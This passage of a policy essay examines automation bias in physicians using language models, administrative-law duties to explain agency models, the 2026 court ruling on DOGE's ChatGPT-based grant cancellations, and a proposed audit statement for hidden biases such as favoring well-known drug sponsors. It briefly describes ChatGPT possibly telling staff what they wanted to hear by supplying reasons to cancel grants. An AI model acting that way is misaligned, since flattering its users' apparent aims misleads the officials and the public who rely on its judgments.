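*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for one such trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

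Physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed group were still correct, so the drop on the cases with errors was probably larger. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial did not measure how physicians perform without it.

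*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that tried to reduce the problem. In the trial, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, calculated from the judgments of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The FDA could use the same method for factual errors. It may not help with a sponsor effect, because the other models may have learned the same bias toward famous companies and would then rate a biased recommendation green.

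Drafting is closer to much of what Elsa does. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

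Experience helps people resist a model's wrong suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. A drug reviewer who has used a tool for months without noticing a mistake has much the same reason to trust it.

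Other evidence is more favorable to human review. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition notes in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions were harder to spot. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, with large differences between studies and a substantial risk of bias. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians with AI assistance from those of physicians without it. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the AI's text. But a hidden variable that changed 3% of decisions might leave the notes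 just as hard to tell apart.

These medical studies mostly concern mistakes that a careful reader could find by checking the case. With a sponsor effect, a single file may contain no error. An experiment on hiring and lending is closer to the sponsor case. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked alone, and others saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality or from one that did not.

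The professionals somewhat favored women when they worked alone, but not when they used the AI that ignored gender. Those who used the AI that considered gender, which strongly favored men, discriminated against women. They followed this AI as readily as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and the screen showed how gender affected each grade.

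Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the bias. The incentives may explain part of the result, since the researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following the AI completely. Still, if professionals adopt a bias they can see on the screen, FDA reviewers are unlikely to remove one that nobody has told them about.

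An auditor could test this by combining the two kinds of experiment. Two groups of experienced reviewers would receive the same past application. One group would also get the list that the drug-application reader wrote for that file. The other would get the list it wrote when the file carried a famous company's name, with the original name restored in the list. Since only the lists differ, any consistent difference between the groups' conclusions across many files would show how much of the sponsor effect remains after human review.

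### When only disagreement needs a reason

The design of a review form can make over-reliance on the model more likely. On some forms, like the SweetREX spreadsheet, staff give a written reason only when they disagree with the model. Managers use this rule for sensible reasons, to learn when the tool is wrong and to stop staff from overriding it on a whim.

But the rule adds work only when a reviewer disagrees with the model. Suppose a reviewer has mild reservations about 10 of the 40 items on the model's list, and each written objection takes half an hour. Objecting to all 10 would take five hours, so with a deadline approaching, the reviewer will probably object only to the worst two or three. Engstrom and Ho describe the general danger as "functional abdication," in which officials with heavy caseloads keep the formal authority to decide but quickly ratify what the model predicts. This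 also makes decisions more consistent, which can look like an improvement.

If reviewers override the model on 4% of items, it is hard for an auditor to tell from the resulting file whether the model was right on the other 96% or the reviewers didn't check them. The agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting items it knows are wrong in practice files. If reviewers reject only a third of those items, their agreement with the model on real files is weak evidence that it was right.

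Having reviewers form their own view before they see the model's output may help more than asking them to be more vigilant. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Reviewers using the drug-application reader currently see its list before they begin. They could instead record their own main concerns, then open the list and note what they changed. This would also give the auditor a before-and-after comparison for every application.

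Adding explanations from the model is less promising. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can also reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check for a misquoted figure in a drug application, but checking whether a summary gives fair weight to four trials takes almost as much work as writing the summary.

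The agency could also ask reviewers to give a short reason for agreeing or disagreeing with the model and to list the pages they checked. Some reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time or have the model write it, so a supervisor could pick a few agreements at random, ask the reviewers to defend them, and compare the cited pages with the access log.

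## Defending the decision in the public record and in court

Reviewers' reasons and access logs can support a decision only if they are in the file when someone challenges it. A court normally judges an agency's decision on the administrative record, meaning the documents before the agency when it made the decision. Judges do not rerun the model and seldom hear new evidence. An agency that tests a model carefully but leaves the results out of the record may be unable to rely on them in court.

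### The duty to explain a model

Agencies based rules on computer models long before language models existed, and the courts worked out what agencies had to explain about those models. As Ascher and Lewis summarize the duty in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methodology, provide a "full analytical defense" of any part that someone challenges, and be "conscious of the limits of the model."

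The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air pollution rules, developed much of this duty in cases about the EPA. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants, which, like gas turbines, the EPA regulates under section 111. The agency required plants to remove between 70% and 90% of the sulfur dioxide, while the Sierra Club wanted 90% at every plant. The EPA had compared the options with a computer model that forecast emissions and costs across the country.

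The court upheld the standard but recognized that such models are imperfect and open to manipulation. As safeguards, it said the agency must disclose the assumptions and data, consider comments on them and admit uncertainty. It also insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer."

In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), small refiners challenged the model the EPA used to predict whether they could meet its new, tighter limits on lead in gasoline. The court held that an agency may use a predictive model if it explains and defends the model, and that judges should reject a model too simplified to support the agency's conclusions. It upheld the main limit but struck down part of the definition of a small refinery because the EPA had not given the public adequate notice of it.

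The EPA has lost in court when its model did not fit the facts. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the agency had used a general model of how gases spread to class an industrial chemical as high-risk, although the chemical does not behave like an ordinary gas. The D.C. Circuit found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the agency had used forecasts of power-plant activity in 2007 to limit nitrogen oxides, but plants in some states were already running more than those forecasts. The court told the EPA to justify the forecasts or change them. The EPA kept them and gave a fuller explanation, which the court accepted in 2004.

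A challenge to the hypothetical gas-turbine model might follow the same course. Suppose a commenter shows that the estimated limit depends heavily on one company's measurements. The EPA might have a good answer, for example that only this company has installed the newest burners. A court would probably accept that answer if the measurements supported it, but would be unlikely to accept a failure to respond to the comment.

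The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to describe its data and methods of analysis when it proposes a rule of this kind. The Act also generally limits court challenges to objections that someone raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period. An auditor who finds the company effect a month after comments close may have to ask the EPA to reconsider the rule and show that it was impracticable to object earlier.

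Drug review has no comment period. A sponsor that disagrees with a complete response letter can ask for a hearing, and can go to court if the FDA then formally refuses approval. But the sponsor can't demand that the agency defend a model if it doesn't know the agency used one.

Ascher and Lewis argue that the duty to explain also covers language models. An agency would have to say how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. This is a sensible extension, but the part of the older duty that requires listing a model's assumptions is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote them as people did for the EPA's power-sector model. For the language model that reads drug applications, the nearest equivalent would be test results that show what changes its answers.

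### Reasons given at the time

An agency must defend a decision with the reasons it gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought during its reorganization. It based the order on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the commission had not used. The commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

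Suppose a sponsor goes to court with evidence that the AI that reads drug applications is harsher on unknown companies. The FDA's lawyers could not defend the refusal by arguing that unknown companies have less manufacturing experience, unless the agency had given that reason when it refused the application. Even if the sponsor won, the agency could reconsider the application and refuse it again on proper grounds.

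Judges also rarely ask what an official was thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied a record. Later cases allow such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. The reasons for this restraint are practical. Officials could otherwise spend much of their time testifying, and most decisions have several motives.

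*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows when the restraint ends. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency could reasonably choose to ask about citizenship, but it voted five to four to reject Ross's explanation as "contrived."

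The Court also said that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because officials might have had other, unstated reasons. This makes it harder to prove pretext with an audit, because a hidden variable can affect a decision even when the stated reason is genuine.

### The 2026 ruling on ChatGPT and humanities grants

*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), from a federal district court in New York, is the most informative ruling so far on an agency decision made with a language model. In April 2025, DOGE staff canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million. One staff member had pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He limited the answer to fewer than 120 characters and did not define DEI.

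ChatGPT's answer was "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarized the project and ended with "#DEI". The staff had not read the grant applications. The termination letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chairman, who testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT.

The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, none of them about AI. In December 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it added about 3,700 documents. Citing *Department of Commerce*, McMahon explained that a court cannot tell whether the stated reasons are real if the record omits material that informed the decision. An AI prompt or output can therefore belong in the record even if the agency considers it informal working material.

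In May 2026 a judge ruled that the DOGE-led cancellations of humanities grants violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument," as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes her conclusion that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes."

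The ruling is less useful when a variable is truly hidden. In this case, DOGE staff typed the criterion into the prompt, so it was visible in the documents without any test of the model. The final judgment also did not rest on arbitrary-and-capricious review, and a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the staff wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. An auditor could test this by submitting the same descriptions with a neutral question, or with a request for reasons to keep each grant, to see how much the wording affected the answers.

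### Whether a hidden variable would prove pretext

No court appears to have decided whether an undisclosed factor inside a model makes an agency's explanation a pretext. The census case involved officials who knew their own purpose and hid it. If the drug-application reader marks down unknown companies and nobody at the FDA knows, there is no such deception. The FDA could say its reviewers sincerely believed the liver findings were serious.

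A sponsor could answer that the agency chose the tool and adopted its output, as DOGE did, and that a false explanation is useless to a court whether or not anyone meant it to be false. This argument is reasonable, but to accept it, a court would have to extend the idea of pretext to cases where no official was dishonest.

The sponsor would probably do better to claim that the FDA relied on a forbidden factor, because that claim does not depend on motive. It could also argue that the agency failed to explain or defend the model. For either claim, the sponsor would need more than an average effect across 400 applications, because courts consider whether an error did harm. Rerunning the sponsor's own file with only the name changed would be more persuasive.

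An audit could also help a sponsor persuade a court to look beyond the record. In the grants case, the judge ordered more documents because the existing ones did not explain how anyone had selected the grants. Evidence that a model responds to company names might similarly justify an order for the prompts, drafts and edit history, although a judge might not agree.

If an audit shows the FDA that the tool favors well-known companies, and the agency keeps using it and still cites only liver toxicity as its reason, it can no longer say that it did not know. A pretext claim against its next decision would be considerably stronger.

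### Whether existing law is enough

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning within existing law on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency. People still choose the goal, and the agency can disclose that goal and how well the model meets it. Such disclosure works well for the gas-turbine model. The EPA could publish the measurements, the code and the measure of error it tried to minimize, and outsiders could find the company effect themselves.

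The argument is weaker for the model that reads drug applications. A vendor trained it for general use, so the FDA did not set its training goal and may not know that goal in detail. The article also came out before agencies had language models like today's.

Ascher and Lewis want a minimum level of human involvement. They argue that officials who merely approve an AI-generated plan have not deliberated, and cite a DOGE proposal that allowed a person 12 minutes to review such a plan for deregulation. But they say they are testing an extreme case and leave more modest uses of AI for later. The sponsor effect is one of those harder cases, because a conscientious reviewer could spend days on one file and never notice the effect. Their requirement that agencies validate a model's output would help only if validation included changing the sponsor's name.

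Ascher and Lewis cite a D.C. Circuit statement that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider public comments. If an AI comment sorter consistently set aside plainly written letters from engineers, an auditor could measure the skew and a challenger could cite this rule. They acknowledge that the rule's limits are unclear.

Under the test that Orbea and Froude propose, courts would look harder at AI that makes value judgments, drafts or analyzes substantive material, or affects people's rights or safety. The drug-application reader would get close scrutiny on all of these grounds. A tool that only retrieved documents for reviewers would get less, even if it ranked studies from well-known companies first. The test helps a judge decide how closely to examine a tool, but the judge would still need an auditor to find a hidden variable.

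### Who should write the rules

In *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, Crews objects to asking judges to create new disclosure duties. His main example is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not base a rule on data known only to the agency. He thinks this holding could cover an AI-written staff report that suggests grounds for a rule, but probably not a tool that sorts public comments. Requiring agencies to disclose prompts would extend the doctrine further.

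Crews sees a risk that the Supreme Court would respond by abolishing the doctrine. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Court told judges not to impose procedures that the statute does not require, and Brett Kavanaugh wrote before joining the Court that *Portland Cement* conflicts with that ruling. Crews would prefer to let agencies develop good practices, perhaps with advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. Courts could then enforce whatever became customary. The 30-day minimum for public comments began as a recommendation and developed in a similar way.

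He may be right about the Supreme Court, but agencies won't develop a custom of reporting sponsor effects if none of them tests for those effects. His objection also has less force for the gas-turbine rule, because the Clean Air Act itself requires disclosure of data and methodology, so a challenger would not need to rely on *Portland Cement*.

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that courts can provide most of the oversight. Judges see cases sporadically and look for individual errors, while an algorithm's faults are systemic, so he trusts agencies' internal rules and continuous evaluation more. A hidden variable that shifts 3% of decisions is a good example of a systemic fault. The humanities grants are a counterexample, because the use of ChatGPT became public only through a lawsuit, and even the acting chairman had not known of it.

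### Whether agencies should use AI at all

The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but recommends safeguards because agencies already use it. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) sets out the group's objections to using AI at each stage of rulemaking. A person would have to check everything an AI tool relied on and look for what it had missed, which Skerry expects would often take longer than having experts build the record themselves.

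A hidden variable strengthens that argument, since checking every cited fact would not reveal it. Skerry also points out that a language model draws on its training data as well as the rulemaking record. This matters for the sponsor effect, because a model that has learned a company's reputation from news articles is using information that is not in the file and that the sponsor cannot respond to.

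Banning AI would not remove every hidden variable, however, because human reviewers can also favor a familiar company. A ban might miss the gas-turbine model if its users did not recognize it as AI.

According to Skerry's summary of *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), John Nay and Troy Paredes expect AI to make regulators more effective and efficient, partly by comparing more variables and assumptions than people could. A model that weighs thousands of variables gives an auditor more to check, but the same computing power can run thousands of paired tests overnight. Their case for AI is stronger if the agency uses some of the time it saves for testing.

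### Lawsuits over disclosure

Most of these arguments assume that people know when an agency has used AI. The National Student Legal Defense Network has been trying to find out through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to many government records. According to its complaint in *National Student Legal Defense Network v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), the group asked the department in July 2025 for records of AI use in rulemaking and received an acknowledgment and a status letter but no documents. It sued on October 2.

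A related suit, filed on September 16, concerns comments on changes to a student-loan forgiveness program, according to Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*. On June 4, 2026, Student Defense (2026) announced further suits over five unanswered requests, two about rulemaking and three about the office that handles complaints from student borrowers. No court appears to have ruled on any of these suits yet.

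Democracy Forward has brought a similar case against four agencies, including the General Services Administration and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, over the use of AI to cut regulations.

A win in a FOIA case would produce documents, not a ruling on whether the use of AI was lawful. The suits also don't prove the allegation that the Education Department used AI on comments. Even if the department complies, it may withhold drafts and internal discussions under FOIA's exemption for deliberations.

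The July 2025 request covers contracts, policies, emails, training materials, system settings and risk assessments. It does not specifically mention prompts and outputs, which were the most revealing documents in the humanities case. A new request should name both.

### The audit statement

An agency could avoid much of this by putting a short audit statement in the rulemaking docket or the drug's review file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar "Model and System Dossier" that records an AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An audit for hidden variables also needs to record the legal status of each factor, the tests nobody ran and what people did with the output. The table gives an example statement for the drug-application reader, with invented entries.

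| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact version and dates of use; the archive holds the prompts, search settings and retrieved text |
| Role | Listed deficiencies and recommended for or against approval; reviewers saw the list before starting |
| Auditor and access | Outside specialists, chosen and paid by the inspector general; black-box queries to the archived version |
| Factors tested | Four: sponsor's name and drug price (forbidden reasons for refusal), severity of the disease (permitted), liver results (required) |
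| Effect of sponsor's name | Major deficiency reported 4.5 percentage points more often for unknown companies (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7; 400 pairs) |
| Effect of price | 0.5 points more often at the higher price (−2.3 to 3.3; 400 pairs) |
| Effects of lawful factors | Responded to liver results and disease severity in the expected direction |
| Tests not done | Combinations of factors; clues to the sponsor other than its name; gene therapies |
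| Human changes | Reviewers deleted 6 of the 40 listed deficiencies, added 3 and reclassified one liver finding as minor |

The statement should give the number of factors tested so that readers can allow for chance findings. The confidence intervals matter for negative results too. In this example, the auditor has shown that price is unlikely to have an effect much above 3 points, but has not ruled out a smaller one.

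For the gas-turbine model, the EPA should file the statement with the proposed rule, along with the measurements, code and fitted formula. Commenters could then rerun the model before the deadline. If EPA staff later refit the model, they should report how the estimate changed. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger," which would require new procedure when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule the system applies.

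An agency's lawyers may worry that such a statement gives opponents evidence. The entry on the sponsor's name certainly would, and an agency could avoid publishing anything awkward by never testing. Caputo suggests that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards, which would reward testing. This is not current law, and it would work only if the standards covered the right things. If they covered only accuracy, an agency could earn deference for a model that favors famous companies.

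Length is also a fair concern. Caputo notes that the EPA's recent revision of its fine-particle standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments, and produced a 200-page explanation. A statement of two or three pages, with the detailed results in an appendix, would be easier for a judge or a commenter to use.

### What the FDA can publish about a drug file

The FDA's regulations protect trade secrets and restrict what the agency can disclose about an application before approval, sometimes including the fact that the application exists. After approval, the agency can release summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, but manufacturing secrets stay confidential. In 2025 it began publishing batches of complete response letters with confidential passages removed, so it has some practice at separating its reasoning from a company's secrets.

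Dividing the audit statement into two parts would solve most of the problem. The general part would describe the model, its role, the tests and the average effects across many applications. None of this reveals how anyone makes a drug, so the FDA could normally publish it once and update it when the model changes. The auditor should check results for small groups before publication, because a separate result for gene therapies could reveal information about a company if only two had applied. The FDA could also publish fictional test applications in full.

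The other part would cover one application, including the passages the model retrieved, its list of deficiencies and the reviewers' changes. It would stay in the review file, and the FDA could give the sponsor a copy with any other company's data removed. If the sponsor sued, the judge could read the complete version under seal. Once the law allows the agency to discuss the application, the public version could state that the FDA used the model, which version it used and whether reviewers changed the model's recommendation.

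An AI vendor may ask the FDA to withhold its system prompt or test results as confidential business information. The FDA can publish the size of a sponsor effect without revealing any weights or code, provided its contract with the vendor allows this.
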